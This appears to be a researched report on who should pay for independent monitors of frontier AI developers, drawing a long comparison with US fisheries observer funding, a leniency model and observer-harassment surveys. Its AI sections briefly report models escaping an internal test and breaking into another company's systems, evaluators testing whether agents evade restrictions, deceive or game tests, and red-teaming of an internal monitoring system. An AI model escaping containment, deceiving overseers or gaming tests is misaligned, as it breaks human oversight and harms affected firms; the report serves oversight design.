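# Who should pay for independent monitoring of AI developers

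## How independent monitoring works and who can pay for it

Independent monitoring means that people from outside a firm check what the firm does and report to someone other than its managers. Accountants do this with company books, and government inspectors do it in meat plants and nuclear power stations. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), promised to let outside experts work inside their offices with roughly the access of an employee. The developer has the money to pay those experts, but it also has the most to lose from a bad report. Fisheries agencies have had the same problem since the 1970s, when they began to put observers on commercial fishing boats, and they have tried several ways of paying them.

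### Observers and the companies that employ them

A fisheries observer is a trained person who sails on a commercial fishing vessel to record its catch, its discards and its compliance with the rules. NOAA Fisheries, the US agency that manages fishing in federal waters, describes the work in *Fishery Observers*. The observer records the vessel's fishing locations and gear, identifies and weighs the catch, including bycatch (animals caught unintentionally), and logs encounters with sea turtles, seabirds and marine mammals. A deployment can last a day or a few months. Afterwards, agency staff review the data with the observer and enter it in databases that scientists use to estimate fish stocks and managers use to track quotas. Observers have no enforcement powers. In 2019, 850 observers logged more than 71,600 days at sea in 54 US fisheries.

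The agency trains and certifies the observers, but an observer provider, usually a private company, recruits and employs them and assigns them to vessels. Who pays the provider depends on the fishery. *NMFS Observer Programs Should Improve Data Quality, Performance Monitoring, And Outreach Efforts* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2004) found three arrangements among the agency's 14 programmes. In most programmes, the agency hired the provider with federal money. Owners of the larger groundfish vessels off Alaska, and of hake vessels off the west coast, paid providers directly, and the agency's only formal control over a provider there was the permit it granted. In one Atlantic scallop fishery, the agency held the contract but the industry supplied the money. In fiscal year 2003, the fishing industry contributed about $14.7 million and the agency $21.8 million.

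### Auditors, evaluators and embedded evaluators

The vocabulary for AI is newer, and people use it loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into a training run. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

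A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safeguards, for instance by trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. A third-party auditor checks whether the developer follows a stated standard or its own commitments. The same organisation may do both. American legislators have added the term independent verification organisation, or IVO, for a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers.

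Until 2026, most evaluators tested nearly finished models remotely, sending them questions and tasks through a connection the developer provided. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such testing comes too late, because developers use their models internally long before release and some of the worst failures can happen then. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the final version could not have caught this. Much of the risk also lies in the procedures around a model (who monitors it, what it is allowed to access, what happens after an alarm), which an evaluator cannot see through a remote connection.

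An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such evaluators first examine whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its own AI agents, whether those agents can get around the restrictions on them, and whether the models deceive people or game their tests at any stage of their development. The work would involve interviews, internal documents and experiments on live systems.

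### Why the firm's own word is not enough

A developer knows much more about its models than its customers or the government do. Publication would be the right remedy for many facts, but some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for giving access to outsiders, who can see what it cannot publish and then release reasoned conclusions about the risks.

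A company could also examine itself and publish only its conclusions. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the same company as the people who want to release it, and that the release date puts pressure on both. Even without that pressure, a close-knit team can persuade itself to dismiss its doubts. Fisheries have a similar problem. The fisheries agency uses captains' logbooks, but scientists worry about how reliably captains report on themselves. For some facts, such as which animals a vessel caught by accident and whether they survived, an onboard observer is often the only independent source.

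When the evidence behind a report is confidential or no longer available, as with fish thrown back into the sea, readers can't check it. They have to rely on the monitor, so it is reasonable to ask what the monitor stood to gain or lose. The monitor's motives would matter fairly little if readers could check the evidence themselves.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. The paper adds two conditions: evaluators must have the means to run and repeat tests, and they must be able to keep working over time. A funder can put pressure on an evaluator, but an evaluator that refuses all funding can do little testing and so has few findings to report.

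### Four questions inside "who pays"

Anthropic has hosted evaluators from the nonprofit METR and the consulting firm Accenture. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work. Part of the difficulty is that "who pays" combines four questions that may have different answers.

The party that pays for monitoring does not necessarily bear the cost. In the Atlantic scallop programme, vessel owners paid for their observers, but a vessel carrying an observer could catch extra scallops to offset the expense. Much of the money therefore came from the scallop stock, a public resource.

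A firm can pay the full cost of monitoring without choosing its monitor. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would assign an accredited auditor to each audit.

A developer can effectively end an embedded evaluator's contract by withdrawing its access, whatever the contract says. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that Anthropic could revoke, at its discretion, any authority METR has over it. That objection would still apply if a charity paid all of METR's salaries.

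Fisheries and AI differ sharply in who receives the monitor's report. In American fisheries, an observer's data goes to the agency even when the vessel owner pays the observer provider. For AI, Charnock and colleagues list options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive material.

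Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies currently largely control what is evaluated, who tests it, the tester's payment and the public release of the results.

The three main funding models differ in how firms pay for monitoring and who arranges it. Under direct contracting, the monitored firm chooses, hires and pays its own monitor. Under a levy, the law requires firms to pay a charge that funds monitoring arranged by a public body. Under a pooled fund, several firms pay into a common fund, and its administrator selects and pays the monitors.

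| | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the monitor | Who can end the contract | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contracting | The monitored firm | The monitored firm | The monitored firm | The firm, plus anyone the contract or the law names |
| Levy | All firms that owe the charge | A public body | The public body | The public body, which may publish it |
| Pooled fund | The firms that pay in | The fund's administrator | The administrator | Whoever the fund's rules name |

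Actual schemes mix these forms. A pooled fund is vulnerable if membership is voluntary, because a firm that cannot dismiss its monitor may still be able to leave the fund, which has much the same effect. The fund's administrator also has to be someone other than the firms' own representatives, or the firms will again be choosing their monitors, as a group.

Taxpayers can pay for monitoring instead of the monitored firm. They fund most American observer programmes and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. A publicly funded monitor does not rely on the firm for income, but the government could cut its funding in the next budget.

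Philanthropists fund a good part of AI evaluation today, and developers also pay for some of it. Philanthropists have no release date to meet, but they may have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluation organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff who move between the two.

Insurers are the remaining candidate to pay for monitoring. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, so it has a reason to want an accurate report rather than a favorable one. Brundage and colleagues find that attractive, but they note that there is little evidence on any of the alternatives and decline to recommend one.

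### When a lenient report pays

A small model helps to show which of the four questions matters most for honesty. Suppose a monitor has found something serious and must decide whether to report it fully or to write something kinder. If the monitor cares only about money, leniency pays when

p × V > q × S

Here p is how much an honest bad report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the value of the future work that would be lost with the client. q is the chance that someone finds out a report was false, and S is the loss that would follow from lost customers, a lost licence or a lawsuit.

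In this example, p = 0.3, V = $10 million, q = 0.05 and S = $20 million. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any industry. An honest report costs the monitor 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, in expected future work. A lenient one costs 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million, in expected penalties, so it is $2 million cheaper. If someone other than the client hires the monitor, p falls to 0.02 as a result, and the other values stay the same, then an honest report costs $200,000. A lenient one still costs $1 million, so the honest report is now $800,000 cheaper. The two reports cost the same when p = 0.1.

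Another option is to leave p at 0.3 and raise q or S. With these figures, q would have to rise above 0.15, or S above $60 million, and both look hard to achieve in AI. Confidentiality makes outside monitors necessary, but it also makes their mistakes hard to discover, which keeps q low. Raising S beyond what the monitor has to lose adds little. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 people, and a $60 million penalty would presumably deter an organisation of that size little more than any other sum that would close it.

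The source of the money does not appear in the inequality. The value of p depends on who chooses the monitor and who can end the contract. The value of q depends partly on who receives the report, since a report with many expert readers is harder to falsify than one with a single reader who would rather not know. A public body can therefore hire a fairly independent monitor with money collected from the firm through a levy. But p applies to whoever does the hiring, so a public body that dislikes embarrassing findings would bring the problem back.

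V, too, should be read broadly, to cover whatever the client can offer later. For an AI evaluator, this includes access to the next model, without which there may be nothing to evaluate. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman adds that an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason to be lenient even if the evaluation is unpaid. A payment that depended on the findings would be worse still, because it would reward leniency even if p were zero. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out such payments. It also asks for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report, which in effect means a low p.

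The model is crude. It leaves out conscience and professional pride, which most monitors have and which belong on the right-hand side. It also treats leniency as a deliberate lie, but a lenient monitor is more likely to narrow a test or put a finding in the appendix, which is much harder to catch. Observers interviewed for the 2004 review thought that colleagues rarely invented data outright, but they knew of some who cut corners, for example by skipping the last haul of a 60-day trip. One regional programme tried to raise q directly by having the provider telephone the captains of a random tenth of each observer's vessels to confirm that the observer had made the trip and to ask about the observer's work. These calls would expose an invented trip but probably not a skipped haul.

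### Why compare AI evaluators with fisheries observers

Embedded evaluators and fisheries observers both work on the premises of the firm they monitor, need its cooperation and are outnumbered by its staff. An observer may spend weeks in cramped quarters with the crew whose catch they are monitoring. In the first embedded assessment at an AI developer, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

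The need for cooperation can distort monitoring even when the firm has no power to hire or dismiss the monitor. In two programmes in the north-eastern United States, the agency gave observers a randomised list of vessels, and observers had to find the captains themselves and tell them that they were required to take an observer. The Office of Inspector General found that some observers kept going back to the same willing captains instead of following the list. Those captains had not hired the observer provider, but they were easier to deal with, and returning to them made the sample less representative. An embedded evaluator who keeps returning to a helpful engineering team would produce the same kind of error.

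The comparison is imperfect because an AI evaluator often has to invent the test, while a fishery observer follows the agency's sampling procedure and a haul has a definite weight. There are also far fewer frontier developers than fishing vessels, so each client is worth more to the evaluator and V is larger.

Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors also work inside the firms they oversee, and in some ways they are closer to the AI case. Fisheries are still a useful comparison because different payers have funded nearly the same job, sometimes in the same waters. Off Alaska, large vessels hire their observers through direct contracts, while small ones pay a levy.

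## Alaska: direct contracts for large vessels and a levy for small ones

The largest observer programme in the United States covers nearly 1,000 vessels that fish off Alaska. Until 2013, owners of groundfish vessels there that had to carry an observer hired one from a provider they chose. The fisheries agency then moved most smaller vessels to a levy and left most larger ones with direct contracts. The two groups fish differently and make trips of very different lengths, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the same agency trains the observers and receives the data for both groups, which removes some of the differences that usually make such comparisons unreliable.

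### When captains chose which trips to have observed

Under the old rules, vessels longer than 125 feet always carried an observer, vessels of 60 to 125 feet carried one for 30% of their fishing, and shorter vessels never did. An owner in the middle group hired the provider and chose which trips counted towards the 30%. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General criticised this in its 2004 review because the agency had no control over when those observers sailed.

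The captain's choice of which trips carry an observer could badly distort the bycatch estimate. Suppose a vessel makes ten trips. It accidentally catches one tonne of halibut on each of seven trips, and five tonnes on each of the other three, which go to different grounds. Its true halibut bycatch is 22 tonnes. If the captain takes the observer on three of the one-tonne trips and the agency scales up from those, it will estimate 10 tonnes, even though the observer's records are correct.

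The Inspector General quoted an independent review from 2000 that had traced the trouble to how the industry hired observers. The government had no contract with the providers, vessels paid them directly, and several providers competed for the same clients. As a result, captains refused to take certain observers and chose when to meet the coverage requirement. This is provider dependence, a monitoring company's reliance on the firms it monitors for future work. A provider that wanted to keep a client had little reason to argue with a captain who asked for a different observer. This pressure came before the vessel left port, so checking the observer's records afterwards would not have revealed it.

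The agency had little leverage over providers off Alaska. It could only revoke a provider's certification, and this was a weak deterrent because it never did so, partly for fear of putting a company out of business. In the north-east, the agency had a contract with its provider and could end it after three bad quarterly reports on data quality.

In December 2002, the agency replaced certification with permits and gained the power to impose fines. It would check applicants for conflicts of interest, criminal convictions, their ratings on federal contracts and any earlier loss of certification. Providers also had to follow limits on reassigning observers to vessels. The conflict-of-interest test cannot have covered the most obvious conflict, because every provider depended on payments from the vessels it monitored. The Inspector General noted that the new rules included no process for checking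 whether providers complied.

The National Marine Fisheries Service (2000), as NOAA Fisheries is formally called, reviewed its own programmes and found that Alaskan vessels generally paid providers on time, but that some paid late or not at all. Government money usually reached the observer programmes several months into the fiscal year, and the agency's south-western office sometimes had to put its observers on unpaid leave while it waited.

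In early 2003, the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, the regional body that develops fishing rules off Alaska, acknowledged that the system could bias the data and that many smaller vessels paid too much for observers relative to their earnings. The Inspector General recommended random sampling the following year, but the new system did not start until 2013. It put vessels and processing plants into two categories. In full coverage, someone monitors every trip and the owner still hires the provider. In partial coverage, the agency selects a sample of trips at random and hires the provider itself.

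The reform ended captains' choice of which trips to have observed. Vessels that carry an observer on every trip have no such choice, so direct contracting can do less damage there. But observer providers still depended for business on the vessels that take most of the catch.

### A voyage on a large vessel

Size is only a rough guide to a vessel's category. Full coverage applies to nearly all vessels that process their catch on board, to motherships that process other vessels' fish, and to trawlers in certain quota schemes. Under some of these schemes, a limit on accidentally caught salmon or halibut can stop a fleet before it has caught all the fish it is after, so owners have a strong reason to under-report those accidental catches. Alaska Fisheries Science Center's *North Pacific Observer Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives as one reason for having an observer on these vessels that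 estimates from similar vessels are weak evidence when the agency wants to prove an owner exceeded a limit.

Suppose a large trawler that processes its catch on board plans to spend ten weeks in the Bering Sea. Its owner arranges for an observer through one of the three companies that hold permits: Alaskan Observers, Saltwater or AIS. The company sends someone the agency has already trained or briefed. In 2024, the agency trained 99 new observers and briefed 205 returning ones. Agency staff may also meet the observer and the vessel's representatives before departure.

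The observer then lives on board, typically for 60 to 90 days, and can send data ashore through the agency's software. Agency staff answer questions and correct errors while the vessel is still at sea. After the voyage, they interview the observer about their sampling methods, using a questionnaire about the vessel and the observer's written description. They also check the data and make sure the observer corrects any mistakes.

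The provider bills the owner. At the 2024 average of $405 a day, including travel, ten weeks would cost about $28,000. Since 2011, providers have had to send the agency a copy of every invoice, showing the dates, the daily rate and the travel costs. The agency keeps individual invoices confidential but publishes averages in its report to the council each June.

Because the data go straight to the agency, the owner's influence comes mainly from choosing the company and deciding whether to use it again.

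In 2024, observers covered all but one of the 1,110 trips that required an observer. The exception was a trip by a hook-and-line vessel fishing for cod. That year, 114 vessels and processing plants paid $10.9 million for 26,953 observer days. Vessels in full coverage took 91% of the fish caught in midwater trawls and 96% of those caught in other trawls.

Some pollock trawlers have replaced their onboard observers with cameras, which are used to check that the crew keeps the whole catch on board. Observers count the salmon when the vessel unloads at a processing plant, and in the Bering Sea the plants hire these observers directly. Although these trawlers are in full coverage, they now also owe the agency a levy for part of their monitoring. Each year the agency converts what it has spent on collecting and reviewing the camera data into a percentage fee on their landings, according to a notice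 in the Federal Register (2026).

### A trip on a small boat

The owner of a 50-foot boat that fishes for halibut with hooks in the Gulf of Alaska enters each planned trip in an online system, up to three at a time. The system then selects trips at random. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *2026 Annual Deployment Plan for Observers and Electronic Monitoring* (2026) gives this boat a 10% chance of selection on each trip in 2026. If a trip is not selected, the boat sails without an observer.

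If the system selects the trip, AIS, the agency's contractor, has to get an observer to the harbour, which may be small and remote. Trips usually last one to five days. The agency trains and debriefs the observers here too, but AIS bills the agency instead of the vessel's owner.

The levy applies whether or not the boat has carried an observer. It is 1.65% of the value of the catch, which the agency calculates from a published standard price for each kind of fish. The agency invoices fish processors and registered buyers by 15 January for the previous year's landings, and they must pay by 15 February (Federal Register, 2025). The money goes into a dedicated fund at the US Treasury and pays for later monitoring.

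Owners who contract directly pay more for each observed day, but the levy is the same with or without an observer, so owners who pay it have no financial reason to avoid being selected. An observer still takes up space on a small boat and records what the crew throws back, and some captains evidently prefer to sail without one. In 2024, owners cancelled 116 of the 840 trips that the system initially selected. The cancellation rate was below 2% for one group of boats with cameras, but 24% for a small group of trawlers that would have taken an observer.

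The agency had expected this. When an owner cancels a selected trip, the system automatically selects the boat's next one. This keeps the number of observed trips the same, but the owner can still delay the observer and so influence when in the year observed trips happen. In 2024, agency staff met with fishermen to explain changes to the system, including the removal of the option to cancel.

Random selection also can't control what a captain does once the observer is on board. In the largest group, boats using hooks or pots in the Gulf, observed trips in 2024 were about 10% shorter than unobserved ones. Captains may have cut trips short to get rid of the observer, but the observed boats themselves were also slightly longer, so the two sets of trips already differed.

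The draw also leaves out boats shorter than 40 feet and those fishing with jigs (lines that the crew jerks up and down). These boats made 1,453 trips in 2024 without any monitoring.

### What the levy can buy

The levy started at 1.25%. According to SeafoodNews' *North Pacific Council Votes To Contain Costs in Complex Observer Program*, the agency could legally raise it to 2% and gave the council that option, but small-boat owners objected loudly. The council settled on 1.65%, which the agency adopted in a rule in July 2020 and still charges. Owners who could no longer choose their monitor could therefore still influence how much monitoring there would be.

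A simple budget identity links the fee to coverage:

coverage = (fee rate × landed value) / (cost per observed day × days fished)

The numerator is the money the levy raises, and the denominator is the cost of observing every day of fishing. The equation is exact only if all the levy money is spent on observers and they have no other funding.

For 2024, the agency billed $3,496,312 in fees, which at 1.65% implies landings worth about $211.9 million. An observed day cost $1,638. Boats in the groups that take observers made 2,638 trips. The agency paid for about 4.8 observer days per observed trip, and if all trips had been that long, these boats would have fished for about 12,700 days. (The true figure is probably a little lower, because some of the paid days were at processing plants.) This gives

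coverage = (0.0165 × $211.9 million) / ($1,638 × 12,700) = $3.5 million / $20.8 million ≈ 17%

Observers covered 483 of the 2,638 trips, or 18%. The agency spent $3.8 million that year, drawing on fees from earlier landings. The landed value also includes fish from boats that carry cameras or no monitor, because their owners pay the same fee. Without their fees, coverage would be lower.

Suppose fish prices fall by 20%, while the boats' catch and days at sea stay the same. The levy then raises $2.8 million, and coverage drops to about 13%, even though the boats are no more honest and the agency needs the data as much as before. To restore coverage to 17%, the agency would have to raise the fee to 2.06%, slightly above the legal cap. Observing every trip would require a fee of nearly 10%, even at the old prices.

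Coverage would probably fall further than this, because each day tends to cost more when the agency buys fewer of them. AIS has to recover its fixed costs from the days it sells, and the agency pays more for the days it guarantees in advance than for optional extra days.

Fees for 2024 were in fact $882,854 lower than for 2023, a drop of 20%. The Alaska Fisheries Science Center put this down to lower prices, lower catches or both. Part of the fall came from a group of cod trawlers that had moved to full coverage and stopped paying the levy. Planned coverage then fell sharply in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026:

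| Boats and area | 2024, achieved | 2025, planned | 2026, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks or pots, Gulf of Alaska | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Trawlers, Gulf of Alaska | 22% | 15% | 20% |
| Hooks or pots, Bering Sea and Aleutians | 48% | 20% | 29% |
| Trawlers, Bering Sea and Aleutians | 80% | 40% | 53% |

The 80% represents 20 trips in a group of only 25. The first row matters most because it covers nearly three-quarters of the trips in these groups. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Council/AP June 2026* (2026) agenda includes a review of the 2025 results.

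Before 2024, the agency grouped boats by type of gear, so earlier rates are not strictly comparable with later ones. In 2013, observers covered about 15% of trips by trawlers and larger hook-and-pot boats, and 11% of trips by the smaller boats. Between 2016 and 2023, excluding the two years of pandemic waivers, coverage ranged from 20% to 32% for trawlers and from 12% to 19% for hook-and-line boats. For pot boats it was usually between 14% and 18%, but it was only 8% in 2017. Random selection made the sample more representative than under the old system but did not guarantee a large sample.

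The drop in 2025 cannot all have come from lower landings. That year, the levy also had to start supporting the camera programme for pollock trawlers in the Gulf. The agency had already been paying for observers at the processing plants there, but they now had to check every delivery from these trawlers for salmon, up from a third in 2024. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council also complained in its *June 2025 Newsletter* (2025) that fee revenue had not been transferred and so could not be used to put observers on boats. It blamed the Commerce Department's financial system and staff changes. For years, the Treasury had also been withholding part of the fee revenue under a 2011 budget law. It used to release the money a year later, but had stopped releasing it by 2022.

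The Alaskan levy depends partly on annual government budgets, although levies are often attractive because they don't. Between 2013 and 2024, the agency committed about $34 million in fees to the observer contract and added about $13 million of federal money, with none in 2018 or 2024. Its $4.75 million budget for 2026 also includes some federal money, and a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 delayed the plan for spending it.

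### Why a levy-funded day costs four times as much

Much of the gap between $405 and $1,638 a day comes from things other than who hires the observers, which weakens the argument for letting vessels hire their own. An observer on a large vessel travels once and then works for two or three months. On a small boat, the same journey may lead to three days of work, often from a remote port and at short notice. AIS also has to cover its observers' training, travel and waiting days from the rate it charges for days on board, and it can't know in advance how many trips the draw will select.

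When invoices for large vessels covered three days or fewer, the typical daily cost was around double the overall average or more. Doubling $405 gives $810, so short deployments might explain about a third of the gap. This estimate is rough because short deployments on large vessels may differ from those on small boats in other ways.

Observers' pay and conditions explain another part of the gap. A federal contractor has to meet government minimums for wages, overtime, health insurance and paid leave, and the government periodically raises the wage minimums. Providers on the large vessels often pay a flat daily rate and may not offer the same benefits. Their daily charges have risen much more slowly than inflation since 2014, while the cost of a levy-funded day has kept pace with inflation. Vessel owners may simply be good at bargaining, but low pay also harms the quality of the data. The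 Inspector General's interviews with more than 25 current and former observers suggested that it took several trips to learn the job properly, so a programme that loses its observers quickly will always have many beginners.

The daily cost matters as much as the fee rate in the budget identity. Since 2014, the annual average cost per day in partial coverage has ranged from $895 to $1,638, with the highest in 2024. At $895 a day, the 2024 levy would have covered about 31% of fishing days instead of 17%. The agency has tried to save money in its latest contract, for example by paying for part-days by the hour. It also offers observers summer work on its own research surveys, which may encourage them to stay.

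Cameras are another way to save money, but someone has to watch the recordings. In 2024, a temporary shortage of reviewers left recordings from 48 trips unwatched at the end of the year. In the smaller of the two hook-and-pot camera groups, coverage was 49% instead of the planned 74%.

### How dependent the providers are

Three companies compete for the large vessels, but two of them do most of the business. In most parts of the full-coverage fleet, fewer than three providers were active in 2024, so the agency could not publish average prices there without revealing confidential information. The levy-funded side has always had a single provider, AIS, which won the first contract in 2013 and then competitive tenders in 2015, 2019 and 2024. AIS also serves large vessels, so it works for vessel owners in one category and for the agency in the other.

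In the previous section's model of leniency, V is the value of the future work that a provider could lose. In 2024, the average client in full coverage was worth about $96,000 a year. For a provider with a third of the market, losing one such client would cost less than 3% of its income. Losing an owner with several vessels would cost more, but most clients are small enough that a provider could survive losing any one of them.

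However, the number of vessels and plants that paid for observers fell from 179 in 2016 to 114 in 2024, partly because pollock trawlers switched to cameras. With fewer potential clients, providers have more trouble replacing one they lose, so they may be growing more dependent on their clients even though the rules have not changed.

On the levy-funded side, AIS depends on the agency, which paid it $3.8 million in 2024. An agency that wants accurate data can use this dependence, because it approves the invoices, supervises the work directly and can choose another company when the contract ends. But the agency may find AIS hard to replace after so many years.

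### The case against industry payment, and the reply

In *NOAA Shifting to Industry Control Over Fishing Observers*, the American campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) opposed a plan to extend the Alaskan model to about 2,100 vessels off the Atlantic coast. PEER's director, Jeff Ruch, compared the plan to handing investigations of white-collar crime to "corporate rent-a-cops". PEER feared that the agency would struggle to act on complaints from privately hired observers, that observers would neglect duties such as recording marine mammals, and that researchers would lose access to much of the raw data. It also quoted the Association of Professional Observers, which blamed the Alaskan system for lower wages, fewer benefits and poorer staff retention.

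PEER cited the critical reviews of the Alaskan programme by the agency, the Inspector General and independent experts. The 2004 review, at least, was mostly about owners choosing when to carry an observer, which the 2013 reform ended. PEER's worry about data also applies poorly to Alaska, since the agency there decides what observers record and receives the results. The complaint about pay is better supported, given how slowly the daily charges have risen.

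The main reply to PEER is that industry payment has bought almost complete coverage of the large vessels. In 2024, observers missed one of those vessels' 1,110 trips, but seven of every eight trips in the largest levy-funded group. The large vessels' owners spent more than three times as much on observers as the levy raised, and their spending did not depend on fish prices or on Congress passing a budget. The law required them to carry an observer on every trip, though, and their payments let the agency enforce that rule without funding the observers itself.

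Complete coverage does not guarantee honest samples. Fishermen's News, covering the programme's annual report for 2014, described allegations that crews had removed halibut from observers' samples or kept it out of them. The agency was investigating, and it sent warning letters to a cooperative of large trawlers and a group of longline vessels that freeze their catch on board. Vessels of this kind hire their own observers, who reported the interference even though their employers depended on such fleets for work. This is evidence against the idea that observers paid by industry stay silent, but nobody knows how many others said nothing. Harassment also does not depend only on who pays, since the highest reported rate of sexual harassment in 2024 was on small boats in partial coverage.

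Vessel owners could keep paying for observers without choosing the provider. The agency could charge large vessels a levy and hire the observers itself, much as it already charges pollock trawlers to review their camera data. The 26,953 observer days in 2024 would then have cost between the $10.9 million that owners actually paid and the $44 million they would have paid at the daily rate for small vessels. The cost would probably have been closer to the lower figure, because the voyages would have been just as long as they were. Some of the extra money would have gone to better pay and benefits for the observers.

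## Harassment of fisheries observers

Observers have to live with the crew, often for weeks, no matter who hires them. Surveys of American observers show that harassment is common and that many who experience it never report it. The surveys provide much less evidence on whether the funding model makes any difference.

### What the surveys asked

In late 2016, the fisheries agency sent an anonymous online questionnaire to current and former observers in every region. Wang and DiCosimo analysed the 553 responses in *National Observer Program 2016 Fishery Observer Attitudes and Experiences Survey* (2019). About a quarter of the observers working that year took part. Of the 428 people who answered the question on harassment, 198 (46%) said they had been harassed at least once in their careers. The questionnaire did not define harassment, so a "yes" could mean anything from a hostile glare to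 a physical assault.

Of those who then answered a question about reporting, 33% had reported harassment every time, 40% sometimes and 27% never. Among the 146 people who had reported an incident, 58% never learned the outcome. About a third were dissatisfied with how the agency or their employer handled the report, and about a quarter were satisfied. The questionnaire had no question about whether anyone acted on the report, so these answers can't show how often that happened.

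The agency's law enforcement office in Alaska then ran its own survey, which was better suited to measuring harassment. In the first round, 19% of the women who responded said that someone had made them fear for their physical safety during 2016, according to Alaska Public Media's *NOAA law enforcement researches sexual harassment, assault among fisheries observers* (2018). *Estimates of disclosure and victimization rates for fishery observers* (Jeroue, Faunce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 471 responses covering 2016 to 2022, except 2020. Between 15% and 27% of Alaska's observers responded each year.

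The office asked about specific behaviours in three categories from federal regulations, rather than asking people whether they had been harassed. Assault is an intentional act that puts someone in reasonable fear of imminent physical harm, so it does not require contact. Sexual harassment, which in this study includes sexual assault, is unwelcome conduct based on a person's sex, gender identity or sexual orientation that interferes with their work or creates a hostile environment. The third category combines intimidation, coercion and hostile work environments. During the year, 247 respondents (52%) experienced at least one of the three.

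Dobson, Kahley and colleagues (2023), in *Harassment and obstruction of observers in U.S. fisheries*, examined law enforcement records of 10,346 fishery violations reported in Alaska and the north-east between 2014 and 2018. They found that 16% related to observers, and that more than 80% of those involved harassment, assault, interference or obstruction. That comes to more than 1,300 reports in five years.

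*Review of NOAA Fisheries Safety Policies and Procedures* (Heinz, Turk and colleagues, 2017) drew on visits to programmes from New England to the western Pacific and conversations with observers, providers and safety trainers, rather than on a survey of observers. According to Wang and DiCosimo, the reviewers judged the domestic safety programmes robust and mature but also found gaps and made 118 recommendations.

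### Estimating unreported harassment

Official reports understate harassment because many people never file one. The Alaskan survey probably overstates it, because people with bad experiences seem to have been more likely to respond. Women, for instance, sent in 54% of the responses but made up just under half of the observers. Jeroue and colleagues therefore used the survey only to estimate how many harassed observers file a report, and scaled up the official count accordingly:

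V = y / p

Here y is the number of observers who filed at least one official report in a year, p is the share of harassed observers who file one, and V is the estimated number of harassed observers.

The researchers put p at 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.51. If 50 of 375 observers file a report in one year, V is 50 / 0.45, or about 111 people, which is 30% of the workforce. The confidence interval gives a range of 98 to 128 people. The researchers' actual estimates for a single year ranged from 22% to 38% of all observers, 24% to 60% of women, and 12% to 24% of men.

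The method assumes that survey respondents who said they had "reported" an incident filed an official statement. If some only told their employer, the true p is lower and harassment is more common than these figures suggest.

The estimates for particular kinds of harassment are less reliable. The highest annual estimate for sexual harassment is 43% of all observers, but the highest for all three categories together is 38%, and these can't both be right. The inconsistency probably comes from dividing by a small and uncertain reporting rate. Only an estimated 18% of sexually harassed observers report it, with a confidence interval from 11% to 29%. Using 29% instead of 11% cuts the estimate of sexual harassment by more than 60%.

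Jeroue and colleagues also concluded that harassment of women had risen since 2017, because official reports increased while the share of victims who reported did not detectably change. That is plausible, but only about 40 harassed observers responded for each year of the survey. The sampling error for a single year is therefore about 15 percentage points either way, so the survey could have missed a moderate change in reporting.

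### Why observers stay silent

In Alaska, harassed respondents who did not report it could choose several reasons. The most common was that the incident had not seemed like a big deal (52%), followed by thinking that nothing would be done about it (47%). 29% did not want to get someone in trouble, 21% feared retaliation, 16% felt guilty and 15% did not want anyone to know. Only 12% distrusted their employer, about the same share as distrusted the agency's staff, and 10% or fewer were afraid of losing their job.

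Some observers may have played down serious incidents. A law enforcement agent reclassified official statements using the legal definitions. Observers had originally labelled 43% of the assaults as intimidation or a hostile environment. They had also put 29% of the sexual harassment statements in a category for disruptive behaviour that had stopped, though in some of those cases the observer may have resolved the problem. A few observers commented that they could not write a statement for every offence because there would be too many.

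In the national survey, 55 people who had never reported harassment gave their reasons. About two-thirds had resolved the situation at sea themselves, 31% thought the agency would do nothing, and 20% worried about retaliation or their professional reputation. Wang and DiCosimo note that the survey was more likely to reach former observers who had stayed in marine work than those who had left the field. It may therefore have missed people whose complaints had ended their careers.

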